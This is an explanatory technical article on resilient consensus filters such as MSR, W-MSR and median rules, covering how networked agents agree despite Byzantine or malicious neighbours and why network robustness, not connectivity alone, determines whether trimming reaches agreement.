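# Resilient consensus filters: how networked agents agree despite Byzantine neighbours, and how network topology affects the benefit

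## What does it mean to agree when some agents misbehave?

Consensus is the task of getting a group of agents to agree on a value when each agent may be able to exchange messages with only some of the others. The agents may be sensors measuring the same temperature, processors synchronizing their clocks, robots moving as a flock or, in experiments from 2025 and 2026, language models settling on a number. Repeated averaging works if every agent follows the rules. Resilient consensus is harder because some agents are faulty or controlled by an attacker, and the others do not know which. In one family of methods, called resilient consensus filters, each agent discards the most extreme values it receives before updating its own. Whether this helps depends a good deal on the network's topology, meaning which agents can receive messages from which others.

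### Agents, links and averages

*Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) models the network as a directed graph whose nodes are the agents. A link from agent j to agent i means that i receives what j sends. The agents with links into i are its in-neighbours, or just its neighbours, and a network is complete if every agent is a neighbour of every other. Each agent i holds a real number xᵢ(t), its value in round t. In each synchronous round, all agents send their current values and then update them at the same time.

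Plain averaging is the following update:

xᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ(t) · xⱼ(t)

The sum runs over agent i itself and its neighbours, and wᵢⱼ(t) is the weight that i gives to j's value. The weights are non-negative and sum to 1, and every weight in use is at least α, a constant with 0 < α < 1. Without this lower bound, the weights can shrink towards zero and the agents can fail to reach consensus. An agent with d neighbours can meet all the conditions by giving itself and each neighbour the weight 1/(d+1), which takes no knowledge of the rest of the network. If every agent follows the rule on a fixed network, the values converge to a common number if and only if at least one agent has a directed path to all the others.

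A single misbehaving agent can pull the others far from their average. In a complete network of four thermometers, each thermometer updates by averaging all four values with equal weights of one quarter. Three start at 18, 20 and 22 degrees, while the fourth sends 50 in every round. After one round the other three all hold (18 + 20 + 22 + 50)/4 = 27.5. They hold 33.1 after the second round and 37.3 after the third. Each round removes a quarter of the remaining distance to 50, so they reach 48.3 after ten rounds and 49.9 after twenty. Without the fourth thermometer, they would have settled on 20 after one round.

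The three working thermometers quickly agree here, but on the wrong value. Giving the stubborn agent a smaller weight would not help, since any fixed positive weight leads to the same limit and only changes how long the drift takes. LeBlanc and colleagues cite earlier proofs that, under plain averaging, one agent that holds its value constant can bring all the others to any number.

### Who misbehaves, and how many

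A normal agent follows the prescribed update rule. The theory distinguishes two kinds of misbehaving agent. A malicious agent may take any value in any round, but it sends the same value to all its neighbours. A Byzantine agent may also send different values to different neighbours. In the network of thermometers, a malicious agent could send 50 to all its neighbours in one round and −10 to all of them in the next, while a Byzantine agent could send 50, −10 and 20 to its three neighbours in the same round.

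Whether the malicious or the Byzantine model fits depends mostly on how agents communicate. An agent can easily send different values to different neighbours through separate point-to-point messages. This is hard when agents broadcast by radio or observe one another directly, because everyone in range gets the same information. Every malicious agent counts as Byzantine under these definitions, so a guarantee against Byzantine agents covers malicious ones too.

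Despite the names, neither definition requires intent, so a thermometer stuck at 50 is a malicious agent. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2012), in *Consensus of Multi-Agent Networks in the Presence of Adversaries Using Only Local Information*, nevertheless allow a malicious agent to know the whole topology, every other agent's value and update rule, and the plans of its fellow attackers. That is far more than most real faults could exploit, but assuming it means the theorems don't depend on a guess about what an attacker doesn't know.

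We have to assume some limit on the number of misbehaving agents. *Unanimity in an Unknown and Unreliable Environment* (Dolev, 1981) explains why with an example. Suppose that you receive a message from z, and everyone else reports having received something different from z. z may be faulty, or you and z may be the only reliable members of the network. Only an assumed upper bound on the number of faults, usually written F, can rule out the second possibility. Normal agents know F, but they don't know which agents are misbehaving, or whether any are.

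The bound can apply to the whole network or to each neighbourhood:

- In the F-total model, at most F agents in the entire network misbehave. With F = 1, a network of a hundred agents contains at most one bad one.
- In the F-local model, at most F of the neighbours of any normal agent misbehave. Picture twelve agents in a ring, each linked to the agents on either side, and let agents 1, 2, 5, 6, 9 and 10 misbehave. Every normal agent then has exactly one misbehaving neighbour, so the bound F = 1 holds although half the network is bad.
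- In the f-fraction-local model, the limit is a share of each normal agent's neighbours. With f = 1/4, an agent with four neighbours may have one that misbehaves, and an agent with twenty may have five.

The ring shows how many agents can misbehave under the local model. The model sets no limit on the total, because misbehaving agents with no link to a normal agent do not count towards any normal agent's bound. The fractional version suits networks in which some agents have many more neighbours than others. LeBlanc and colleagues took the idea from models of social contagion, in which people adopt a behaviour once a certain fraction of their contacts have done so.

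### What counts as success

Let m(0) and M(0) be the smallest and largest initial values among the normal agents. The normal agents achieve resilient asymptotic consensus if two conditions hold for every choice of initial values:

- Agreement: there is a number L such that xᵢ(t) tends to L, as t grows, for every normal agent i.
- Safety: in every round, the value of every normal agent lies between m(0) and M(0), endpoints included.

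Neither condition includes the misbehaving agents' values, so those values need not converge, and an extreme starting value among them does not widen the permitted range.

A network can satisfy agreement without safety, or safety without agreement. With the thermometer stuck at 50, the others still reach agreement, but safety fails in the first round, when they jump to 27.5 although none of them started above 22. If the fourth thermometer instead alternates between sending 22 and 18, the three normal agents stay between 18 and 22, so they are safe, but they end up swinging between about 20.3 and 19.7 forever. Their values match in each round but never settle to a limit, which the definition of agreement requires.

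Together the conditions imply a third, usually called validity, which requires the final value L to lie within the normal agents' initial range. This follows because a sequence that stays in a closed interval cannot have a limit outside it. Safety is stronger than validity because it also covers the rounds before the values settle. A rule that moved the thermometer readings up to 50 and then back down to 20 would satisfy validity but violate safety, and a control system using the readings in the meantime would have acted on values outside the initial range.

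The definition does not require the agents to agree on the average of their initial values. In his doctoral thesis, *Resilient Cooperative Control of Networked Multi-Agent Systems*, LeBlanc (2012) sorts consensus problems by how tightly they constrain the result. Some allow any common value, and some require a particular function of the initial values, such as their mean. Resilient asymptotic consensus falls in between. If an attacker shifts the thermometers' result from 20 to 21.9, the definition is still satisfied. This hardly matters for sensors whose correct readings lie close together, because any value in the range is a fair estimate. But if the normal agents start at 0 and 100, the guarantee is nearly empty, because it allows any result between those values.

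### Exact agreement and the one-third limit

Computer scientists had posed a stricter problem more than thirty years earlier: exact agreement, in which all normal agents stop after finitely many rounds with the same value. Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980) studied it for processors in a complete network in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*. They began by observing that exchanging values once and averaging them is not enough, because a faulty processor can report different values to different processors, and then each normal processor computes a different average.

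Their remedy was to have the processors agree on the inputs before computing anything. Each normal processor builds a list with one entry for every processor. All normal processors must end up with the same list, in which the entries for normal processors must be correct but the entries for faulty ones can be anything. The normal processors then get the same average because they apply the same function to the same list.

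Pease and colleagues proved that n processors, F of them faulty, can reach this agreement if and only if n ≥ 3F + 1. According to the paper's publication page, people had generally assumed until then that three processors could tolerate one fault. To see why three are not enough, suppose C is faulty and sends 1 to A and 2 to B. When A and B exchange the values they received, A cannot tell whether C sent two different values or B is misreporting. Because B might be the faulty one, in which case C's true value is 1, A must record 1. By the same reasoning B must record 2, so their lists differ.

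A fourth processor, D, breaks the tie. In the first round, every processor sends its own value to the others, and in the second, it passes on what it received. Each processor then has three reports about each of the others, one direct and two relayed, and it records the majority value. Suppose that C sends 1 to A but 2 to B and D. A has one report of 1 and two of 2, so it records 2. C doesn't relay its own value, so B and D have the same three reports and also record 2. If C had sent three different values, no processor would find a majority and all would record the same default. With F faults, the procedure takes F + 1 rounds, and in each round after the first, the processors relay the reports they received in the previous one.

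The one-third limit arises because faulty processors can misreport what others told them. If each processor attaches an unforgeable signature to its messages, a faulty relay can withhold a message but cannot alter it unnoticed, and Pease and colleagues showed that the limit then disappears. The word "Byzantine" came slightly later, from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which retold the problem as a story about generals surrounding an enemy city who must agree on a battle plan by messenger, though some of them are traitors. With unsigned messages, the loyal generals can succeed only if they make up more than two-thirds of the total.

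### Networks with missing links

All this assumes that every pair of agents has a direct link. For other networks, *The Byzantine generals strike again* (Dolev, 1982) added a requirement on connectivity, the smallest number of agents whose removal splits the network (or n − 1 for a complete network of n agents). Exact agreement despite F faulty agents is possible if and only if n ≥ 3F + 1 and the connectivity is at least 2F + 1. The ring of twelve has connectivity 2, so it cannot withstand even one Byzantine agent, and neither can a larger ring.

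The number 2F + 1 comes from counting paths. By Menger's theorem, any two agents in a network with connectivity 2F + 1 are joined by at least 2F + 1 paths that share no intermediate agents. A sender can send one copy of its value along each path. Each faulty agent is on at most one of these paths, so at most F copies arrive corrupted and at least F + 1 arrive intact. The receiver accepts a value once F + 1 copies match. This works when the sender is reliable, but a faulty sender may send different values along different paths, so the agents must also compare what they received, as in a complete network.

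With fewer paths, neither this method nor any other works. Dolev gives the example of four agents in a square, where x and y sit at opposite corners and can communicate only through u and w. The one-third rule allows one faulty agent among four. But if u passes on x's value unchanged and w alters it, y receives two different values and can't tell which is correct, even if it knows that either u or w is faulty.

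Tseng and Vaidya (2012) point out in *Exact Byzantine Consensus in Directed Graphs* that connectivity above 2F is necessary only when links run both ways, while the one-third limit is also necessary when links are directed.

### Approximate agreement, and doing without relays

Approximate agreement lets the normal agents stop with slightly different values, as long as these are within a small distance ε of one another and inside the range of the normal agents' initial values. Dolev, Lynch and colleagues (1986) showed in *Reaching Approximate Agreement in the Presence of Faults* that a much simpler procedure suffices for this goal in a complete network. In each round, every agent sends its value to all the others, drops the most extreme values it receives and averages a selection of the rest. If n ≥ 3F + 1, the spread of the normal agents' values at least halves in every round. Normal thermometers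 that start between 18 and 22 degrees would come within 0.1 degrees of one another in at most six rounds.

Relaxing the requirement of exact agreement also makes agreement possible in asynchronous networks, where agents cannot tell a slow agent from a crashed one. In such networks, no algorithm that is guaranteed to terminate can reach exact agreement if even one agent may fail. Approximate agreement is still possible, although the algorithm of Dolev and colleagues needs more than five times as many agents as faults. Resilient asymptotic consensus is closely related to approximate agreement. In a synchronous network, it is approximate agreement with the rounds continued forever, so that the gap between the well-behaved agents' values shrinks to zero in the limit.

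Dolev and colleagues still needed a link between every pair of agents. Path-counting methods do not, but they require a receiver to know that two copies of a message travelled by separate routes, since otherwise a single faulty relay could have produced all the copies. Dolev offers two ways to do this. The agents can plan the routes in advance, and the receiver, which must know them, discards any message whose recorded route does not match. Alternatively, the agents can work without a map of the network, but then each relay must add to the message the name of the neighbour it came from, and every agent needs a list of the network's members. Either way, an agent handles information about parts of the network that it has no direct contact with. LeBlanc and colleagues object that such methods tend to require a lot of computation and are poorly suited to large networks whose links change.

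Resilient consensus filters discard extreme values on incomplete networks too, and they do so without relaying messages. Each agent needs only the bound F, its own value and the values its neighbours have just sent, and it sends only its own updated value. The tradeoff is that whether a network is safe now depends on robustness, a stricter property than connectivity.

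## How does a trimming filter work?

Resilient consensus filters, also called trimming filters, all rely on the same counting argument. If at most F of an agent's neighbours misbehave and the agent drops the F highest and F lowest values it receives, every remaining value lies between two values that normal agents hold. The filters differ in whether an agent may drop its own value and in how it combines the remaining values.

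### Reduce, select, average

Dolev and colleagues designed their filter for complete networks. Each agent makes a list V of the latest values of all n agents, including its own, and computes its next value in three operations:

xᵢ(t+1) = mean(select(reduce(V)))

The reduce operation removes the F largest and F smallest values. The select operation then keeps the smallest remaining value and every F-th value after it, and the mean operation averages the values kept.

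The select step skips some of the values that survive trimming, which speeds up agreement in the worst case. Suppose there are seven agents with F = 2, and the five normal ones hold 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1. The two Byzantine agents both send 0 to normal agent A and 1 to normal agent B. After trimming, A has 0, 0 and 1 left, while B has 1, 1 and 1. If both averaged all their remaining values, A would move to 1/3 and B to 1, leaving a gap of two-thirds of the original spread. With the select step, A averages only the lowest and highest of its three values and moves to 1/2, so the gap is one half.

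This works because any two normal agents receive the same values from the normal agents, so their lists differ in at most F places. If each agent then picks values F places apart, neither agent's first pick can exceed the other's second, and so on up the lists. The averages of their picks therefore differ by at most 1/c of the normal agents' spread, where c is the number of values each agent picks. With thirteen agents and F = 2, nine values survive the trimming and c is 5, so each round shrinks the spread to a fifth or less. Dolev and colleagues proved that no function whose result always stays within the normal agents' range can guarantee a greater reduction in a single round.

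In *Reaching approximate agreement with mixed-mode faults*, Kieckhafer and Azadmanesh (1994) worked with a family of such rules called Mean-Subsequence-Reduced (MSR) algorithms. The agent reduces the list, selects a subsequence of what remains, and takes its mean. Engineers have used MSR algorithms to synchronize clocks and to gather robots at one point, usually assuming that every agent receives messages from every other agent.

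### Setting the agent's own value aside

Vaidya, Tseng and Liang (2012), in *Iterative Approximate Byzantine Consensus in Arbitrary Directed Graphs*, studied a simpler rule on networks with missing and one-way links. An agent with dᵢ neighbours sorts only its neighbours' values, drops the F largest and the F smallest, and averages the rest with its own value:

xᵢ(t+1) = (xᵢ(t) + sum of the remaining values) / (dᵢ + 1 − 2F)

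The agent's own value is therefore always included. The rule also leaves out the select step and uses every value that survives the trimming. The argument for skipping values only holds when agents have almost identical lists, and agents with different neighbours don't.

An agent needs at least 2F neighbours to carry out this rule, but Vaidya and colleagues proved that agreement against F ≥ 1 Byzantine agents can be guaranteed only if every agent has at least 2F + 1. Suppose an agent has only 2F neighbours, and F of them report values above its own while the other F report values below it. If the high group is faulty, moving up could take the agent outside the normal agents' range, and if the low group is faulty, moving down could do the same. The agent cannot tell which group is faulty, so it has to keep its current value. The same requirement applies to any rule that never widens the normal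 agents' range and computes an agent's next value only from its current value and the ones it has just received.

### W-MSR, step by step

In W-MSR, the weighted version of MSR that LeBlanc and colleagues analysed, each agent uses its own value as the reference point for trimming. In every round, each normal agent i does the following:

1. It collects its neighbours' values and sorts them.
2. It counts the values strictly larger than its own. If there are F or more, it discards the F largest. If there are fewer than F, it discards all of them.
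3. It does the same at the other end, discarding the F smallest values, or all the values strictly smaller than its own if there are fewer than F.
4. It moves to a weighted average of its own value and the values it has kept.

As a formula, the last step is:

xᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ(t) · xⱼ(t), summed over agent i itself and every neighbour j not in Rᵢ(t)

Here Rᵢ(t) is the set of neighbours whose values agent i has just discarded, and xⱼ(t) is the value that j sent to i. The weights meet the same conditions as in plain averaging. The simplest choice is to give every weight the same value, 1/(1 + dᵢ − |Rᵢ(t)|). Under the f-fraction-local model, each agent replaces F with f times its own number of neighbours, rounded down.

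Suppose an agent holds 5, its neighbours send 1, 4, 6, 7 and 40, and F = 1. Three values are larger than 5, so the agent discards the largest, 40. Two are smaller, so it also discards the smallest, 1. With equal weights, it moves to (4 + 5 + 6 + 7)/4 = 5.5. Averaging all six values equally would have moved it to 10.5.

The older filters give 5.5 here too. The results differ when the agent's own value is at one end of the list. Suppose the agent holds 1 and its neighbours send 4, 5, 6, 7 and 40. No value is smaller than 1, so under W-MSR the agent discards only 40 and moves to (1 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 7)/5 = 4.6. The table compares the rules on both cases, with F = 1 and equal weights.

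| Rule | Own value 5, neighbours 1, 4, 6, 7, 40 | Own value 1, neighbours 4, 5, 6, 7, 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | keeps everything, moves to 10.5 | keeps everything, moves to 10.5 |
| Trimming the whole list, as in MSR | keeps 4, 5, 6, 7, moves to 5.5 | keeps 4, 5, 6, 7, moves to 5.5 |
| Vaidya and colleagues | keeps 4, 5, 6, 7, moves to 5.5 | keeps 1, 5, 6, 7, moves to 4.75 |
| W-MSR | keeps 4, 5, 6, 7, moves to 5.5 | keeps 1, 4, 5, 6, 7, moves to 4.6 |

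A filter that trims the whole list removes the agent's own value, 1, even though it is the only value the agent can be sure did not come from an attacker. The rule of Vaidya and colleagues keeps the 1 but removes the 4. Removing the 4 is unnecessary, because a value above the agent's own cannot pull the agent below the normal range.

W-MSR also uses all the values that survive trimming, whereas an MSR rule may use only a subsequence of them. MSR gives the values it uses equal weight, but a W-MSR agent may weight them unequally and change the weights from round to round.

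The set of discarded neighbours can also change every round, so even on a fixed network, the agents behave as if links switched on and off depending on the current values. When every agent follows the rule, plain averaging needs only one agent with directed paths to all the others to reach agreement. With trimming, those paths no longer guarantee agreement, which requires a more robust network.

### Why no normal agent leaves the range

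Safety, by contrast, holds on every network. Let m(t) and M(t) be the smallest and largest values among the normal agents in round t. The safety lemma states that if at most F neighbours of each normal agent misbehave, every normal agent that uses W-MSR has a next value between m(t) and M(t). LeBlanc and Koutsoukos, in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Asynchronous Robust Networks*, prove it by counting:

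1. Suppose that normal agent i keeps a value v that is larger than M(t). No normal agent holds such a value, so v came from a misbehaving neighbour.
2. Agent i is itself normal, so its own value is at most M(t), and v is strictly larger than it.
3. An agent keeps a value strictly larger than its own only after discarding F others at least as large. Agent i must therefore have discarded F values that were also above M(t).
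4. Those F values came from misbehaving neighbours too. Together with the sender of v, this makes F + 1 misbehaving neighbours, which contradicts the assumption.

By the same argument applied to the lowest values, agent i keeps no value below m(t). Its next value is a weighted average of numbers between m(t) and M(t), with non-negative weights that sum to 1, so it also lies between them. This is true of every normal agent, so M(t) never rises and m(t) never falls. All normal agents therefore stay within their initial range, which is the safety condition.

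The proof uses only the values that one agent receives in one round, so it holds whatever a Byzantine neighbour sends to other agents and however the rest of the network is connected. It also covers the F-total model, because an agent cannot have more than F misbehaving neighbours if the whole network has at most F misbehaving agents.

In the earlier example, three working thermometers read 18, 20 and 22 degrees and a fourth is stuck at 50. With F = 1 and equal weights, the thermometer at 18 discards the 50 and moves to 20. The one at 20 discards 18 and 50 and moves to 21, and so does the one at 22. The two at 21 then stay put, while the third, now at 20, closes two-thirds of its remaining gap to 21 in each round. All three therefore settle on 21, whereas plain averaging drew them towards 50. The result is still a degree above the 20 they would have reached without the faulty thermometer,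 and a cleverer attacker has more ways to steer it within the safe range.

An agent that never changes its value also satisfies the safety lemma, so safety does not guarantee agreement. Suppose that F = 1 and an agent has a single neighbour. The agent discards the neighbour's value whenever their values differ, so it never moves and can reach agreement only if the others move to its value.

### What an agent needs to know

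None of these rules requires an agent to work out which neighbours are misbehaving. In the example with values 1, 4, 6, 7 and 40, the agent discards 1 and 40. If the neighbour that sent 40 is an attacker, this removes the attacker's value. If the attacker is instead the neighbour that sent 6, the agent discards two values from normal agents and keeps the attacker's. This is still safe, because 6 lies between two normal values.

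Identifying the attackers would let the agents use every honest value, but LeBlanc and Koutsoukos object that doing so, like relaying messages, takes a lot of computation and requires knowledge of the network beyond an agent's own neighbourhood.

A W-MSR agent needs the bound F, and the guarantee holds only if no agent has more than F attacking neighbours. If two neighbours are attackers but F is set to 1, an agent that holds 5 and receives 1, 4, 6, 40 and 41 will discard 1 and 41, keep 40 and move to 13.75. If F is set too high, agents can discard useful values. With F = 3, an agent that holds 5 and receives 1, 4, 6, 7 and 40 discards all five values and stays at 5. An operator who is unsure how many agents could fail must weigh the risk of letting an attacker through against the risk that agents ignore all their neighbours.

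Agents must also know which neighbour sent each value, an assumption Vaidya and colleagues state explicitly. The counting argument depends on it. If one attacker could submit several values under different names, it could fill all F discarded places and still get another value through.

The filters keep no record of past behaviour either. Dolev and colleagues allow at most F faulty agents at a time, but these can be different agents at different times, so the total over a long run can be much larger than F. In a synchronous network, an agent that recovers from a fault can rejoin by sending any value, collecting the others' values and filtering as usual. If the thermometer stuck at 50 starts working again while the others are at 18, 20 and 22, it trims the 18 and its own 50 and moves to 21. A W-MSR agent would keep its own 50, discard only the 18 and move to about 30.7. Always keeping one's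 own value is sensible while that value is sound, but an agent recovering from a fault should replace it first.

### Medians and slow networks

Zhang and Sundaram, in *A Simple Median-Based Resilient Consensus Algorithm*, replaced the trimmed average with a median, the middle value of a sorted list:

xᵢ(t+1) = λ · xᵢ(t) + (1 − λ) · median of the neighbours' values

The constant λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives its own value. With λ = 1/2, an agent at 5 that hears 1, 4, 6, 7 and 40 moves halfway to the median of 6 and again reaches 5.5. For an agent with 2F + 1 neighbours, taking the median means dropping F values from each end and keeping the one that remains, and with more neighbours it drops more.

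The update no longer uses F, so an agent can apply the rule without knowing it. The network's designer must still take F into account, because each agent needs at least 2F + 1 neighbours to keep the median within the normal range. Meeting this condition does not guarantee agreement. *Community Consensus* (Gava, Vékássy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of two groups with different starting values, in which every agent has more neighbours in its own group than in the other. Each agent's median is then its own group's value, so no agent changes its value. To avoid this deadlock, a network must have excess robustness, a property that compares how many neighbours an agent has outside a group with how many it has inside. The paper also uses this effect to let well-connected communities settle on separate values.

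All the rules so far assume that every message arrives before the round ends. In an asynchronous network, an agent that waited for all its neighbours could wait forever, because an attacker may stay silent. LeBlanc and Koutsoukos therefore modify W-MSR so that every message carries its round number, and an agent with dᵢ neighbours updates as soon as it has dᵢ − F values for the current round. The agent still trims up to F values from each side, because the missing messages may be from slow but normal neighbours, and all F attackers may be among those it has heard from. The proof of the safety lemma still applies unchanged.

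The drawback is that agents have less information. If the 40 is late in the first example, the agent at 5 has only 1, 4, 6 and 7. It discards 1 and 7 and stays at 5. Two agents may also hear from different sets of normal neighbours, so their lists can differ more than before. In a complete network, the lists may differ in 2F places instead of F, so Dolev and colleagues select every 2F-th value in their asynchronous version. Vaidya and colleagues report that their own rule requires each agent to have at least 3F + 1 neighbours in an asynchronous network, up from 2F + 1, and that the total number of agents must exceed 5F.

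## Why is a well-connected network not always enough?

Trimming keeps the normal agents in their safe range on any network, but it can leave them stuck at different values. High connectivity, which the theory of exact agreement relies on, does not prevent this.

### Two groups that never meet

LeBlanc and colleagues give an example with eight agents in two groups of four, X and Y. Each agent has two-way links to the other three agents in its own group and to two agents in the other group. The network's connectivity is 5. Suppose that F = 2, that all eight agents follow W-MSR, and that the agents in X start at 0 and those in Y at 10. In the first round, each agent in X does the following:

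1. It receives three 0s from its own group and two 10s from Y.
2. Two of these values are strictly larger than its own, so it discards the two largest, which are the two 10s.
3. No value is smaller than its own, so it discards nothing at the other end.
4. It averages its own 0 with the three remaining 0s and stays at 0.

By the same steps, each agent in Y discards two 0s and stays at 10. The second round starts with the same values as the first, so the groups remain ten apart forever, even though no agent has misbehaved. Plain averaging with equal weights would have moved X to 3.3 and Y to 6.7 in the first round, and all eight agents would have converged to 5.

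Exact agreement despite two Byzantine agents requires at least seven agents and a connectivity of at least 5. This network meets both requirements, so agents that relay messages could reach agreement in it even if two of them were Byzantine. Agents that trim, however, fail to agree even when none of them are Byzantine.

Larger networks can fail in the same way. LeBlanc and colleagues prove that for any n and any F from 1 to ⌊n/2⌋, there is a network of n agents with connectivity ⌊n/2⌋ + F − 1 on which W-MSR does not guarantee agreement. (The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down, and ⌈ ⌉ rounding up.) When n is even, the network consists of two complete groups, X and Y, of n/2 agents each. Each agent has exactly F neighbours in the other group, staggered so that no two agents in a group have the same F neighbours unless F = n/2. Suppose you try to split this network by removing c agents from X,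 where c is at least F. The n/2 − c agents left in X have at least n/2 − c + F − 1 neighbours in Y between them, and you would have to remove all of those too. Splitting the network therefore takes at least n/2 + F − 1 removals, whatever c is.

Zhang, Fata and Sundaram (2012), in *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion*, use a network of two groups with F = 1, where each agent has one neighbour in the other group. With a hundred agents, you would have to remove fifty to split the network, but the groups still fail to agree if each agent discards the highest and lowest values it receives. At the other extreme, F = n/2, every agent is linked to every other. Eight agents with F = 4 still fail to agree, because each discards all four values from the other group.

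### What connectivity measures

Connectivity measures the number of separate paths through the network, but these help an agent only if other agents pass messages along them. A W-MSR agent has only its own value and its neighbours' current values, so it cannot check one neighbour's value against reports that arrive by other routes.

No other safe rule that uses only this information would do better on the eight-agent network. An agent in X cannot rule out that both 10s come from faulty neighbours and that every normal agent holds 0, so it must stay at 0. Vaidya and colleagues use this argument to prove that a network must meet a certain condition for any such rule to work. This condition is stricter than their requirement of 2F + 1 neighbours per agent, which the eight-agent network meets.

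The condition for consensus changes gradually as messages are relayed further. In *Reaching Approximate Byzantine Consensus with Multi-hop Communication*, Su and Vaidya (2014) let messages travel up to l hops. With l = 1, their condition is the local one that Vaidya and colleagues found. If all links run both ways and l is at least the length of the longest path, it becomes the familiar requirements that n ≥ 3F + 1 and connectivity is at least 2F + 1.

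Messages may have to be relayed over many hops even when all the agents are close together. Su and Vaidya consider a wheel, where a hub is linked to every agent on a ring. Any two agents are at most two hops apart, and the connectivity is 3, which is enough to tolerate one Byzantine agent if messages can travel any distance. But with 42 agents on the ring, messages must be able to travel 11 hops. If the hub is Byzantine and the two halves of the ring hold different values, some agent has to hear from the other half by two separate routes around the ring. The agent in the middle of its half needs the shortest relays for this, and it is 11 hops from the other half in each direction.

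Vaidya and colleagues show that hypercubes have the same weakness as the two-group network. In a d-dimensional hypercube, each agent has a label of d binary digits and links to the d agents whose labels differ from its own in one digit. The connectivity is d, but if you divide the agents by their first digit, each has only one neighbour in the other half. A ten-dimensional hypercube has 1,024 agents and connectivity 10, yet its agents can fail to agree with F = 1.

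A network with one-way links can fail to reach agreement even when it is almost complete. In another example from Vaidya and colleagues, agents 0 to 6 are arranged in a circle, and each sends its value to everyone except the agent just before it. F is 2, and agents 5 and 6 are Byzantine. Suppose agents 0 and 2 start at 0, while agents 1, 3 and 4 start at 10. The Byzantine agents send 0 to the first group and 10 to the second. Each normal agent receives at most two values that differ from its own, so it discards them and keeps its current value.

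### Reachable groups and robust networks

In all these examples, no normal agent hears enough from outside its own group. LeBlanc and colleagues therefore define a property of groups that depends on what one member hears directly:

- A non-empty group S is r-reachable if at least one agent in S has at least r neighbours outside S.

In the eight-agent network, X and Y are 2-reachable but not 3-reachable. If one agent in X had three neighbours in Y, it would discard two 10s and keep the third. It would then move towards Y, and the rest of X could follow.

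The corresponding property of the whole network is robustness:

- A network of at least two agents is r-robust if, for every pair of disjoint non-empty groups, at least one of the two groups is r-reachable.

The definition covers all pairs of groups because any two might hold the highest and lowest values. Only one group in each pair has to be r-reachable, since the gap can close if either group's values move. Some agents may be in neither group.

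Four agents are connected in a square, with links 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–1. The network has connectivity 2, and every agent has two neighbours. Testing whether it is 2-robust requires checking 25 pairs of groups. In 22 of them, at least one group is a single agent, and that group is 2-reachable because its only member has two neighbours. For the other three pairs, the table lists the agents with at least two neighbours outside their own group, first for the square and then for the square with a diagonal link between agents 1 and 3.

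| Pair of groups | Square | Square with link 1–3 |
|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} and {3, 4} | none | 1 and 3 |
| {1, 4} and {2, 3} | none | 1 and 3 |
| {1, 3} and {2, 4} | all four | all four |

The square fails in the first two rows, so it is only 1-robust. With the diagonal, at least one group in every pair is 2-reachable, so the network is 2-robust.

### When the best-placed agents are malicious

A group may be r-reachable because of one agent, and that agent may be malicious. LeBlanc and colleagues describe a 3-robust network with two disjoint groups, in each of which only one agent has three neighbours outside its group. With F = 2, two malicious agents in those positions can block agreement by keeping their starting values. Every other member of the two groups has at most two outside neighbours and discards the values those neighbours send.

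The problem is easier to check in a five-agent network with every link except the one between agents 4 and 5. This network is 3-robust. In any pair of disjoint groups, if one group is a single agent, that agent has at least three neighbours outside the group. Otherwise, one group must have exactly two members. If that group includes agent 1, 2 or 3, that agent is linked to all three agents outside the group. If the group is {4, 5}, both members are linked to agents 1, 2 and 3.

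Now let F = 2, with agents 1 and 4 at 0 and agents 2, 3 and 5 at 10. If agent 1 is normal, it receives three 10s, discards two of them and moves to 3.3. If agent 1 is instead malicious and stays at 0, agent 4 receives only two 10s and discards both. The agents at 10 receive at most two 0s and discard those too. No agent moves, so one malicious agent is enough to prevent agreement.

To rule this out, LeBlanc and colleagues also count how many agents have enough outside neighbours. For a given r, let q(S) be the number of agents in S with at least r neighbours outside S. A group is (r,s)-reachable if q(S) is at least s. A network of n ≥ 2 agents is (r,s)-robust, for s between 1 and n, if every pair of disjoint non-empty groups S₁ and S₂ meets at least one of three conditions:

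- q(S₁) = |S₁|, meaning that every agent in S₁ has at least r neighbours outside S₁.
- q(S₂) = |S₂|, the same for S₂.
- q(S₁) + q(S₂) ≥ s.

If the third condition holds and s is larger than the number of malicious agents, at least one of the agents counted must be normal. The first two conditions are needed because a small group may not have s members. If every member of a group qualifies, so does any normal agent in it.

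The five-agent network is not (3,2)-robust because, in the pair {1, 4} and {2, 3, 5}, only agent 1 has three neighbours outside its group. The square with a diagonal is (2,2)-robust. Two agents qualify in each of the first two rows of the table, and all four qualify in the third. In the remaining pairs, a single-agent group meets one of the first two conditions.

An (r,s)-robust network is also robust for any smaller r or s, and (r,1)-robustness is the same as r-robustness. LeBlanc and colleagues rank networks by r first and use s only to break ties. By this ranking, a network can be more robust than one with higher connectivity. For example, their 3-robust network with connectivity 3 ranks above the eight-agent network, which has connectivity 5 but is only 2-robust.

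### Degree, connectivity and expansion

The weakest useful level, 1-robustness, holds exactly when at least one agent has directed paths to all the others. This is also the condition for plain averaging to work when every agent follows the rule. If there is no such agent, the network contains two separate groups whose agents receive nothing from outside their group, so neither group is 1-reachable.

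In an r-robust network, every agent has at least r neighbours. For r ≥ 2, this follows from comparing a single agent with the group of all the others. Agents in the large group have at most one neighbour outside it, so the single agent must have r. The same argument, applied to an agent together with some of its neighbours, shows that each agent in an (r,s)-robust network has at least r + s − 1 neighbours if s < r, and at least 2r − 2 if s ≥ r. Each agent in a (3,2)-robust network therefore has at least four neighbours, so a (3,2)-robust network of five agents must be complete.

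An r-robust network with two-way links has connectivity at least r. If removing fewer than r agents could split it, each agent in the remaining pieces would have fewer than r neighbours outside its own piece, because all of those neighbours would be among the removed agents. No piece would then be r-reachable, but r-robustness requires at least one of any two disjoint groups to be. LeBlanc and colleagues also show that an (r,r)-robust network with r ≥ 3 has connectivity at least ⌈3r/2⌉ − 1.

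With r = F + 1, (r,r)-robustness implies a connectivity of at least ⌊3F/2⌋ + 1 and at least 2F neighbours per agent. The same two thresholds apply to exact agreement despite malicious agents when agents relay messages. *Exact Byzantine Consensus on Undirected Graphs under Local Broadcast Model* (2019) proves that this connectivity is necessary, and *Byzantine Consensus under Local Broadcast Model* (2019) presents an algorithm for which the two conditions together are sufficient. LeBlanc and colleagues still cite the older threshold for this case, a connectivity of 2F + 1. Meeting both conditions is not sufficient for trimming. The eight-agent network is a counterexample for F = 2, where both thresholds are 4, because it has connectivity 5 and five neighbours per agent.

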